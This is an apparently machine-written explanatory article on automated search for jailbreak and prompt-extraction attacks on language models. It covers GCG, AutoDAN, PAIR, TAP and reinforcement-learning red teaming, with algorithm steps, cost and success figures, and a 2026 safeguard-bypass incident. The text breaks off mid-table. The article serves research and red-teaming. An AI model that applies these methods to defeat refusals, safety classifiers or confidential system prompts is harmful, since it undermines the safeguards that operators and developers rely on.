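# Automated search for prompts that make language models reveal prohibited or protected content

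## What is withheld, and how finding it becomes a search problem

Automated prompt search uses a computer program to find inputs that make a language model reveal something its developer or operator meant it to withhold. The program sends the model a prompt, scores the reply and uses the score to decide what to send next. Researchers call the model or application under attack the *target*. In many methods, a second language model, the *attacker model*, writes and revises the prompts. A *judge*, which may be a model, a fixed rule or a person, decides whether a reply achieves the goal. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a target produce content it was trained or instructed to refuse. *Red teaming* is attacking a system in its owner's interest, to find its faults before someone else does.

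### What stands between a user and an answer

A public chatbot is built on a language model, which its developer first trains on a vast amount of internet text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer then trains the model on example answers and on people's comparisons of alternative answers. Training on these comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use both kinds of training to make the model helpful and to make it decline some requests. This safety training changes what the model tends to write but does not reliably remove what it has learned. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers may try to restore the suppressed capabilities.

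A company that builds a product on the model adds a *system prompt*, which is a set of plain-language instructions that the software places before the user's input. NIST's example tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. In explaining its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI says it wants them to follow a chain of command that includes its own rules and the instructions of developers and users. The models learn this ranking in training. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. It compares these weaknesses to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name.

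Many applications also use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the software fetches documents that match the user's question from a knowledge base and adds them to the model's input. When a user asks the financial assistant about a company's cash flow, the software fetches the company's quarterly results, but the user sees only the model's answer.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters around Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, monitor each exchange and block what looks like dangerous cybersecurity work. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. It also analyses past use for patterns of misuse. Anthropic does not expect any single layer of protection to be enough on its own, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune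 to jailbreaks.

### What an attacker may be after

An attacker may want content that the model refuses to produce, the developer's hidden instructions, or private documents in the model's input. The test for whether a search has succeeded differs a good deal among these three targets.

A model composes prohibited content on request, so there is no original to check it against, and whether the result is harmful enough to count is a matter of judgement. A system prompt is an exact text, so a tester who has it can compare the model's reply with it word for word. An outsider without the original has to work out whether the model recited its instructions or made some up. Retrieved documents are also exact texts, but a knowledge base may hold thousands of them, so researchers measure *coverage*, the share of the knowledge base that an attack has recovered.

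How much a leak matters depends on the operator. NIST notes that system prompts may be relevant to security and that attackers may try to steal them. Anthropic, in notes on Fable 5's safeguards, says it does not intend to prevent techniques that reveal Claude's system prompt, because it publishes the prompt. A hospital with patient records in its knowledge base could hardly allow techniques that reveal those records.

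In the simplest version of each attack, the attacker is the user. In an indirect *prompt injection*, someone else hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read, to divert it from the user's task. The same search methods apply to both cases with little change.

### The problem in symbols

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, stated the problem in a form general enough for all of these goals. Let V be the vocabulary, the set of all tokens, and V* the set of all token sequences of any length. A prompt P is a member of V*. The target writes its reply R = (r₁, …, r_L) one token at a time, each drawn from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it:

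q(R | P) = q(r₁ | P) × q(r₂ | P, r₁) × … × q(r_L | P, r₁, …, r_{L−1})

The judge is a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns 1 or 0. The attack is then the following task:

find P such that Judge(P, R) = 1, where R is sampled from q(· | P)

An objective O states plainly what the attacker wants, which defines what both the attacker model and the judge look for. For example, a library might run a reading assistant whose system prompt forbids it to say who committed the murder in a certain detective novel. O is that the reply identifies the murderer, and the judge can be a one-line rule that looks for the name. Even this rule makes errors, because an innocent plot summary will also mention the murderer as a character. Errors are harder to spot when the content is harmful.

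Since R is a random draw, a prompt succeeds only with some probability, p(P) = Pr[Judge(P, R) = 1]. If p is 0.1, a single attempt fails 90% of the time, but 20 independent attempts with the same prompt have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one success. Any claim that a target resists attack therefore needs to include the *query budget*, the largest number of prompts the search may send to the target for one goal. Chao and colleagues ran 30 parallel conversations of at most three rounds each, which limits the budget to 90 prompts. They also set the target's sampling temperature to zero, so that it picks the most likely token at each step, which removes most of the randomness.

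### Why the space is hard to search

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰ strings of 20 tokens, or roughly 10⁹⁰. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that GCG, a gradient-guided attack from 2023, takes 500 steps with 512 queries per step to find a suffix of that length. That is 256,000 tries, a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and real prompts can be much longer than 20 tokens.

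Research on image classifiers limited attackers to changing each pixel by up to a small fixed amount, so that the picture still looked the same to a person. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on why attacks on language models are difficult to study, point out that no comparable limit makes sense for jailbreaks. The developer wants no harmful reply to any input, so an attacker may try any input.

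The size of the search space would matter less if an attacker could improve a prompt in small steps. For an image, the attacker can compute a gradient, the direction in which to shift every pixel so that the classifier's error grows, and take a small step that way. Words are discrete, so there is no small step from one to the next. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes gradient-based attacks on language models as much slower and less reliable than those on images. Nasr and colleagues add that a slight change of wording can alter a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, and Rando and colleagues call this kind of optimisation close to random search. *Survival of the Most Influential Prompts* (2023) presents the ordinary, non-adversarial search for a prompt that improves a model's score on a task as the same sort of combinatorial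 problem, also without usable gradients.

Almost all of the 10⁹⁰ possible strings are gibberish, so that count can overstate the difficulty of the search. An attacker model proposes readable sentences about its goal. These are a tiny fraction of all strings but succeed far more often, so 90 tries can be enough. Skilled people also search among such sentences, and both Rando and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that expert humans still found attacks that automated methods missed.

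The search also gets little feedback. *RL-JACK* (2024), a paper on attacks by reinforcement learning (training by reward), examines the obvious design, in which a prompt earns a reward only if the reply contains no refusal phrases. Successful prompts are so rare that the reward is almost always zero, and learning may decay into random search. If a prompt has a 2% chance of success, a refusal carries only about 0.03 bits of information, while a success would carry 5.6. A score of 0 or 1 also hides differences between failures. The library's assistant might decline to discuss the novel at all, or it might discuss the clues and decline only to name anyone. Both replies would score 0, though the second is plainly nearer the goal. *RL-JACK* therefore argues for a graded reward that measures how far the reply answers the question. Another remedy is to give the attacker model the full text of the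 refusal, so that it can use details the score omits.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions describe a four-step loop that underlies most *adaptive attacks*, which are attacks designed or tuned against the specific defence being tested. They used this loop to attack 12 published defences.

In the library's case, the program would *propose* a batch of questions about the novel, send them to the assistant, and *score* each reply, say from 0 for a flat refusal to 10 for the murderer's name. It would then *select the questions that scored best* and *update* whatever produces the questions, so that the next batch starts from what worked. It would repeat this round until a reply satisfies the judge or the budget runs out.

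Methods differ mostly in how they propose prompts and update the search. Gradient-based search uses gradients to suggest which tokens to swap. Reinforcement learning uses a language model as the proposer and adjusts its weights after each round to favour prompts that scored well. Genetic search keeps a population of prompts and, in Nasr and colleagues' version, has a language model write variations on them without changing that model's weights. Nasr and colleagues count human red teaming as a fourth method, which they represented with an online contest of more than 500 participants. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Capital One researchers, describes a similar cycle in systems built on attacker models, in which an attacker writes, an evaluator assesses the exchange, and the attacker receives the assessment.

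What the program can use for a score depends on its access to the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Weights (white-box).** The attacker holds the model itself, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients.
- **Output probabilities (black-box with logits).** The attacker sends prompts and sees how likely the target considered each possible token.
- **Text only (black-box, generation only).** The attacker sees the reply and nothing else.

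Access to probabilities partly solves the problem of thin feedback. Suppose a change of wording raises the chance that the reply opens with agreement from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The target still refuses, but the searcher now knows which wording was better. With text alone, a refusal doesn't show how close the prompt came, and the search relies on its judge. NIST also distinguishes finer levels of access, such as whether a service lets users change the sampling temperature. Full access to one model can also help in attacking another through *transfer*, which is when a prompt found on one model also works on another. An attacker can search on an open model and then try the result on a closed one.

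Researchers differ in how much computing they allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow a great deal because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they don't call a defence secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. Anthropic counts it as a gain that its classifiers make jailbreaks take more resources to produce. A defence that fails Nasr and colleagues' test can still be worth having for that reason, so a claim that somebody "broke" a model is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's computing budget.

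### Who searches, and the quarrel over publishing

Developers and outside evaluators search for prompts that elicit withheld content before a system is released. Purpura and colleagues give cost as the main reason to automate this work, since human testers are expensive and can therefore cover only a limited number of cases. They add that crowdsourced prompts tend to follow templates. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams spent a combined total of thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Academics search for such prompts to test published defences. Abusers can use the same methods, and Anthropic says it wants to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious actors can use them.

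Fable 5 also showed that a single finding can have large consequences. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model in response to a report in which Amazon researchers described a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on July 1, a day after the controls ended. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the new classifier it trained in response blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms. The news site Techzine reported that Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had read the report, denied that any jailbreak had occurred. In terms of the formal problem, the disagreement was about the judge, since everyone had the same P and R. Techzine also reported that more than a hundred security experts wanted the controls lifted.

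The case for publishing attacks comes from computer security, where the custom is to report a flaw responsibly so that its owner can fix it. Anthropic endorses this custom for software because, it says, defenders gain more from such reports than attackers do. The custom suits jailbreaks less well. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to patch, and its draft scale for jailbreak severity gives a technique the highest "discoverability" score once it is public, so publication alone can raise the severity rating. Nasr and colleagues provide a better argument for publishing attacks. Most of the defences they studied had reported near-zero attack success, and it took stronger attacks to show that those figures were misleading.

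In the best-known complaint from inside the field, *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando argues that yet another fictional framing or encoding teaches nobody anything new. His post, published on the machine-learning conference site ICLR Blogposts, has little to do with whether such papers help abusers. It compares the literature to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small gains in accuracy, and asks for work that exposes unknown weaknesses in systems whose makers claim they are robust. Some colleagues answered that even incremental papers train people and build shared knowledge, and he largely agrees. Others said that deployed systems are getting harder to break. Rando accepts this, but credits most of it to closed products with many components, which outsiders find increasingly hard to examine.

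## From hand-written tests to gradient search, 2019 to mid-2023

Automated search took over red teaming, which people had done by hand. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the US military began red teaming in Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. For chatbots, red teaming came to mean paying people to talk to a model and try to make it misbehave.

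*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected hand-written attacks on a large scale. The company recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks, each a conversation with a model that usually lasted one to four turns. At every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and the team used these choices to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. At that rate, wages for the whole collection would total roughly $58,000 to $74,000.

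About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the money bought less variety than the total number of workers suggests. Among models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, those with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) also resisted the workers much better than those with 2.7 billion, so each successful attack on a larger model takes more paid attempts.

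### Language models as testers

Earlier in 2022, a DeepMind team had used a language model to write the test questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and also used Gopher as the attacker. The attacker wrote a question x, the chatbot gave a reply y, and a classifier estimated the probability r(x, y) that the reply was offensive. The team had trained the classifier, a smaller Gopher with 1.4 billion parameters, on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. It labelled about 85% of utterances correctly.

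The team compared four ways of producing questions. The simplest was to give the attacker model the start of a numbered list of questions and let it continue. Half a million questions written this way drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%), although the classifier rated only 2.3% of the questions themselves as offensive.

The next method put five of these questions into the attacker model's prompt as examples, favouring those that had worked. It chose each with a probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the question's score, so a question scoring 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one scoring 0.1. A third method, supervised learning, trained the attacker model further on the successful questions so that it would write more like them.

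The fourth method was *reinforcement learning*. A model produces an output and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The algorithm doesn't need anyone to supply correct answers. It also doesn't need access to the internals of whatever produces the reward, so the method works against a black-box target too.

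Here the attacker model wrote a whole question one token at a time, and the reward arrived after the chatbot had replied. The reward was −log(1 − r), which grows steeply as the classifier becomes more certain that the reply is offensive. The algorithm, called advantage actor-critic, also trains a *critic*, which predicts the reward. It then adjusts the attacker model's weights in proportion to

(reward − predicted reward) × ∇ log p(x)

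where p(x) is the probability that the attacker model writes question x, and ∇ log p(x) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 1. A question with r = 0.9 earns 2.3, so the update makes the question more likely. A question with r = 0.1 earns only 0.1, so the update makes it less likely.

*RL-JACK* later found that rewards in jailbreak search can be too rare to learn from. Perez and colleagues had an easier start, because they began with the attacker model from the supervised method, whose questions already succeeded 8.7% of the time. Their difficulty was that an attacker model can earn high rewards by asking one good question for ever. To discourage this, they added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token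 probabilities have moved. A setting α divided the weight between the two aims:

total loss = α × KL penalty + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss

Lowering α let the attacker model optimize more strongly for reward, but made its questions less varied. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions' wording overlaps, so a higher score means less variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
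|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Successful examples in the prompt | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

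At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker model repeatedly asked the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, a question the chatbot answered badly. A developer therefore learns little from the 42.3% figure about how many different faults the chatbot has. Plain sampling succeeded far less often but produced more varied questions. At α = 0.4, the attacker model's questions roughly matched the human-written ones in both success rate and variety.

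The team could look for other faults with the same method by changing the judge. Using a rule that flagged any reply containing 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training data, they found 1,709 leaks among the replies to the original half million questions. In 821 of them, the leaked passage occurred only once in the training data. Another 100,000 questions, this time about phone numbers, drew 3,206 replies that contained one. Of the numbers in those replies, 72 appeared exactly once in the training data, and some were real people's mobile numbers. The team also traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data, which a developer could delete.

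Perez and colleagues recommended the method as a complement to human testers. A classifier for offensive language doesn't detect misinformation, and a flawed one may also miss offensive replies. Their target model was also easy to attack by later standards, because its polite behavior came from a hand-written prompt.

### Triggers made of tokens

Perez and colleagues wanted questions that a real user might ask. Another line of research had no such requirement and searched directly for whatever tokens had the desired effect. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences that would push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. If t is an input, a the trigger and ỹ the chosen output, the task is

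find a that minimises the average over t of Loss(ỹ, f(a; t))

where f is the model and the loss is low when the model favours ỹ.

The search started from a common word, repeated, and replaced tokens step by step. To choose replacements it used the gradient, which requires white-box access. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the gradient gives the slope of the loss along each of those numbers. If e(u) is the embedding of the present token u and e(v) that of a possible replacement v, then

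change in loss ≈ (e(v) − e(u)) · ∇Loss

This estimate is fast enough to compute for every token in the vocabulary. The idea came from HotFlip, an earlier attack on text classifiers. Wallace and colleagues added a beam search, which keeps several promising sequences at once and measures their actual loss.

Adding a single word, called a trigger, cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on sentence pairs where the first sentence implies the second. Another trigger, found on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, made both that version and one three times as large write racist text. These triggers were often nonsense, but by 2020 *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* had described triggers that looked natural to human readers.

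GPT-2 had no safety training, so the trigger did not have to overcome a refusal. Chat models trained to refuse were harder to attack, and some researchers reported in 2023 that they could not find reliable attacks by automatic search.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for a string of tokens, called a *suffix*, to add after the user's unchanged request.

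The objective is the likelihood of a compliant opening. In the case of the library's reading assistant, the attacker would specify a first sentence in which the assistant agrees to name the murderer. If that sentence consists of tokens y₁ to y_H and x is the whole input, suffix included, then

Loss(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σ log p(y_j | x, y₁, …, y_{j−1})

The attacker can write this target without knowing the murderer's name. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that began by agreeing would usually go on to answer. They had the opening restate the request because a suffix that changed the subject could also make the model agree, but to something else.

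The loss also gives the search graded feedback, which a plain refusal does not. Suppose the opening has eight tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%. The whole opening then has a probability of 0.4% and a loss of 5.5. If a new suffix raises each token's probability to 90%, the probability of the whole opening rises to 43% and the loss falls to 0.8.

In the main experiments the suffix had 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change just one of them, too many to test at every step. GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist:

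1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens whose substitution should lower the loss most. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each to measure its true loss.
4. Keep the best one and start again.

The testing in step 3 matters because the gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in an embedding. Replacing a token changes the embedding much more than that, so the gradient may be a poor guide to the resulting loss. A token near the top of the shortlist can make the suffix worse.

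GCG differs only slightly from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues measured how often each method could make a model output an exact harmful string, giving both the same number of tests per step. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's more carefully trained model, GCG succeeded for 57% and AutoPrompt for 3%.

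### What the search costs

A full run of 500 steps takes 256,000 evaluations for one goal. Without the gradient, testing every single-token swap would take 320 million. The total is still over 2,800 times the 90 prompts that Chao and colleagues allowed. The attacker runs these evaluations on a copy of the model, and each takes much less computation than a full reply because it only measures the probability of a fixed opening. Sending 256,000 requests to a commercial service at one per second would take three days.

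In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that GCG took an average of 922 seconds per request on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, running it on all 520 harmful requests in their version of AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues had introduced, would take about 133 hours.

An attacker can avoid running a separate search for each request by searching for one suffix that works on many. Zou and colleagues did this with 25 requests, adding a new one whenever the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. Each candidate suffix needs up to 25 evaluations, so a run can take as many as 6.4 million. The finished suffix can be reused without further searching, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat it succeeded on 84% of 100 requests that were not used in the search.

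### Unreadable strings and uneven transfer

GCG's loss has no term for readability. The search keeps whichever swap makes the target opening more likely, and since nearly all token strings are gibberish, the result is usually gibberish too. Zou and colleagues noticed legible fragments in some suffixes, more often when they optimised against several models and requests together.

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of jailbreak prompts. GCG's prompts averaged between 459 and 1,532, depending on the target, while a hand-written jailbreak scored 23.

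Against closed models, GCG depends on transfer. Zou and colleagues searched on Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco, and tried the results on 388 new requests. They counted a success if any of four suffixes worked:

| Target | Request alone | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for GPT-4 is 53.6%. Single suffixes did worse, reaching at most 79.6% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. The team made the best GPT-3.5 suffix by joining three shorter ones.

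Zou and colleagues suggested that similarity between models explains part of this pattern. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so a suffix that worked on Vicuna had a good chance of working on GPT-3.5. They also saw signs of overfitting, in which a search finds suffixes that depend on peculiarities of the model it runs on. In one run, the success rate on other models rose during the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the models used in the search did not get worse.

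A small experiment in the same paper suggested that rewording prompts in ordinary language could also help. For each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of the prompt, which GCG leaves unchanged. Nearly all of these requests then succeeded.

### AutoDAN's genetic search

AutoDAN, published in October 2023, searches for readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. It starts from a jailbreak that people had written and shared online, and uses a language model to reword it into a varied population. Each prompt's fitness is the log-likelihood that the target model assigns to a compliant opening, the same quantity that GCG optimises. AutoDAN needs the target's output probabilities to compute this, but not its gradients.

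In each round, the fittest prompts survive unchanged. The algorithm draws parents from the rest, with the probability of choosing prompt i proportional to e^(Sᵢ). It swaps sentences between pairs of parents, and sometimes has the language model reword the offspring. The full version also works on single words. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, and substitutes high-scoring words for their near-synonyms elsewhere. The search stops when the target's reply contains no refusal phrase or the rounds run out.

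AutoDAN's prompts had perplexities between 39 and 54, and unlike GCG's, they kept their success rates when a perplexity filter screened the target's inputs. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8% of requests and GCG on 45.4%. AutoDAN prompts found on that model worked on Vicuna 72.9% of the time, compared with 13.7% for GCG's.

Liu and colleagues suspected that meaningful text inherently transfers better between models. Their data support this only in part, because prompts that AutoDAN developed on Vicuna worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat just 6.4% of the time. The human-written starting text also accounts for some of AutoDAN's success. It succeeded on 34.2% of requests to Vicuna before any search, and in a simpler version of the algorithm, starting from it raised success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 27.3% to 41.5%.

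AutoDAN took 715 seconds per request, nearly as long as GCG, and it still needed probabilities that many commercial services do not provide. Researchers next wanted a search that produced readable prompts using only the target's text output and far fewer queries. Chao and colleagues' PAIR and another method, TAP, both took this approach in late 2023, using attacker models that read the target's replies.

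### Gradient attacks in 2025 and 2026

The success rates above are for models from 2023. Zou and colleagues showed their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected their published examples to stop working. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that the latest models have better defences against such suffixes.

Tests on newer open models have also exposed a weakness in the objective. Restating the request in the target opening was supposed to keep the model on topic. But in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), GCG suffixes made two Qwen2.5 models comply with off-topic replies, such as ones about Marvel characters or fitness tips. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the replies averaged below 0.05. The attack still had some effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged about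 0.28.

A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count those Marvel replies as successes. *SlotGCG* (2026) guards against this error by having GPT-4 check whether a reply fulfils the request. Some early scores have the same problem. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 97.1% to 87.5% when Liu and colleagues had a language model recheck the results.

Researchers still build on GCG. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, lists successors that change several tokens at once or aim for better transfer. It also describes a different method called AutoDAN. Like the genetic search, this method aims for readable text, but it uses gradients and optimises single tokens. *SlotGCG*, also a GCG variant, studies where in a prompt the added tokens should go.

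In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues called gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommended searching in ordinary text. But their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt, compared with 98% for their reinforcement learning attack.

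## Attacker models that refine prompts and search trees, late 2023

In October 2023, Chao and colleagues published Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which needs only the target model's text replies. After each failure, an attacker model assesses what went wrong and writes another prompt in ordinary language. In December, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which tries several revisions of each prompt and discards the least promising.

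### One PAIR conversation

The researcher gives the attacker model an objective, a description of its task and a few examples. The program then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt P.
2. The program sends P to the target and receives a reply R.
3. The judge reads both and gives a score S, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. If S is 1, the search stops and returns P. Otherwise the program adds P, R and S to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model tries again.

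If C is that conversation so far, q_A the attacker model's probability distribution and q_T the target's, one step of the search is

P ~ q_A(· | C),  R ~ q_T(· | P),  S = Judge(P, R),  C ← C + [P, R, S]

The attacker model writes each prompt P from the whole of C, which holds every earlier prompt, reply and score. The program opens a new conversation with the target for each attempt, so the target's reply depends only on P and the target has no record of the requests it refused earlier. A successful prompt therefore works without the exchange that led to it, and an attacker can try it unchanged on another model.

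Before each new prompt, the attacker model has to write a short assessment of the last attempt and say what it will change. Reasoning in writing before answering often improves a model's answers. Success on the open model Vicuna fell from 93% to 87% when Chao and colleagues dropped this requirement, and to 76% when they instead dropped the examples from the instructions. The same pair of models scored 88% in the main experiment, so chance could explain most of the six-point drop but probably not the larger one.

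The judge in the main experiments gave only a 0 or a 1, so the attacker model had to infer from the reply how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

### Breadth against depth

PAIR can run many conversations, or *streams*, in parallel. With N streams of at most K steps each, the query budget is N × K. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of three steps, for a limit of 90 queries. The same budget would also allow a single stream of 90 steps, or 90 unrelated prompts with no refinement.

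The best split between the number of streams and their length depends on whether the next refinement is more likely to succeed than a fresh start. The team tested this by running streams against Vicuna to a depth of 12. Successes came most often at the first or second step, and each further step added less. In streams of more than 50 steps, the success rate dropped because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. The team therefore preferred many short streams.

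A hypothetical example shows why breadth helps. If each prompt independently has a 2% chance of success, sending one prompt from each of 30 streams gives a 45% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98³⁰), and sending all 90 prompts gives an 84% chance.

The streams are not really independent, though. Each starts with an empty conversation, and Mehrotra and colleagues later found that many of the opening prompts followed nearly the same strategy. If 30 openings amount to only ten different ones, the 45% in the example falls to 18%. Chao and colleagues tried to create variety by sampling the attacker model at temperature 1 and by writing three versions of its instructions, each based on a different kind of persuasion. This may not have added much, since on Vicuna one version alone found 82 jailbreaks and all three together found 88.

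### PAIR on 100 behaviours

The main test used JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories. The attacker model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. The judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that the team chose after comparing six judges. For comparison, the team ran GCG on the two open targets and tried ten popular hand-written jailbreaks from a public website. The figures below come from the paper's 2024 revision, and the GPT-4 in the table is a preview version from January 2024.

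| Target | PAIR | Queries per PAIR success | GCG | Hand-written, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | – | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | – | 3% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | – | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | – | 17% |

PAIR worked well against some commercial models and almost completely failed against others. Chao and colleagues attribute its failures against Llama-2 and the Claude models to those models' extensive safety training, and suggest that an attacker would need to adjust PAIR's instructions or settings by hand to make progress against them.

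The paper's title describes jailbreaks in twenty queries. In this test, that holds only for Vicuna and for the three successes on Claude Instant. The title fits better with a separate test on 50 AdvBench requests, where the average number of queries was below 20 for five of the seven targets.

The queries-per-success figure also excludes queries from failed searches. A failed search uses all 90 queries, so an attacker would send GPT-4 an average of about 58 per request (0.48 × 23.7 + 0.52 × 90), or 121 per success. The same calculation for Llama-2 gives about 2,200 queries per success, still a small fraction of the 256,000 evaluations in a GCG run.

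PAIR was also much faster than GCG and needed less hardware. Against Vicuna, it took an average of 34 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost about three cents in fees, while GCG took 1.8 hours per request on an Nvidia A100.

PAIR's advantage in success rate is less certain. On the AdvBench requests, GCG succeeded against Llama-2 54% of the time and PAIR only 10%, which reverses their order in the table. An attacker who has the weights and plenty of computing time may still do better with a gradient-based attack.

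The choice of attacker model matters too, and a more capable one is not always better. With Vicuna as the target, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suggest that safety training made GPT-3.5 less effective as an attacker. GPT-3.5 also had more trouble producing the required output format.

### How TAP grows and prunes a tree

PAIR cannot concentrate on a stream that is going well. Each stream produces one prompt per step, and the program sends every prompt to the target, even one that has drifted from the objective. TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, changes both. Its judge, called the *evaluator*, also checks prompts before the target receives them, and the program uses the evaluator's scores to choose which prompts to develop further.

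TAP stores its prompts in a tree. Each node holds a prompt and the conversation that produced it, and three settings limit the growth: the branching factor b, the width w and the depth d. Starting from the original request, each round has four stages:

1. **Branch.** For every surviving node, the attacker model writes b new prompts.
2. **Check the topic.** The evaluator compares each prompt with the original request, and the program deletes any that no longer ask for the same information.
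3. **Query and score.** The program sends the remaining prompts to the target. The evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as success and ends the search.
4. **Keep the best.** If more than w nodes remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores.

The search stops after d rounds if it has not succeeded. Mehrotra and colleagues set b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. Each branch keeps a separate conversation, so a failure in one does not influence the prompts in another.

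A PAIR stream is the special case in which b = 1 and the program skips both deletions. The attacker model then writes one prompt at each step, the target always receives it, and there is only one node to continue from. Standard PAIR runs many of these streams in parallel.

### A round of a word-guessing game

Suppose a chatbot hosts a word-guessing game, with instructions to give clues but never say the secret word, "lantern". The attacker's goal is to get a reply that contains the word. This small example uses b = 4, w = 2 and invented scores.

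| Candidate | Topic check | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks outright for the word | Pass | A polite refusal | 1 |
| B guesses "candle" and asks for the answer if that is wrong | Pass | "Candle" is wrong, but the object also gives light | 4 |
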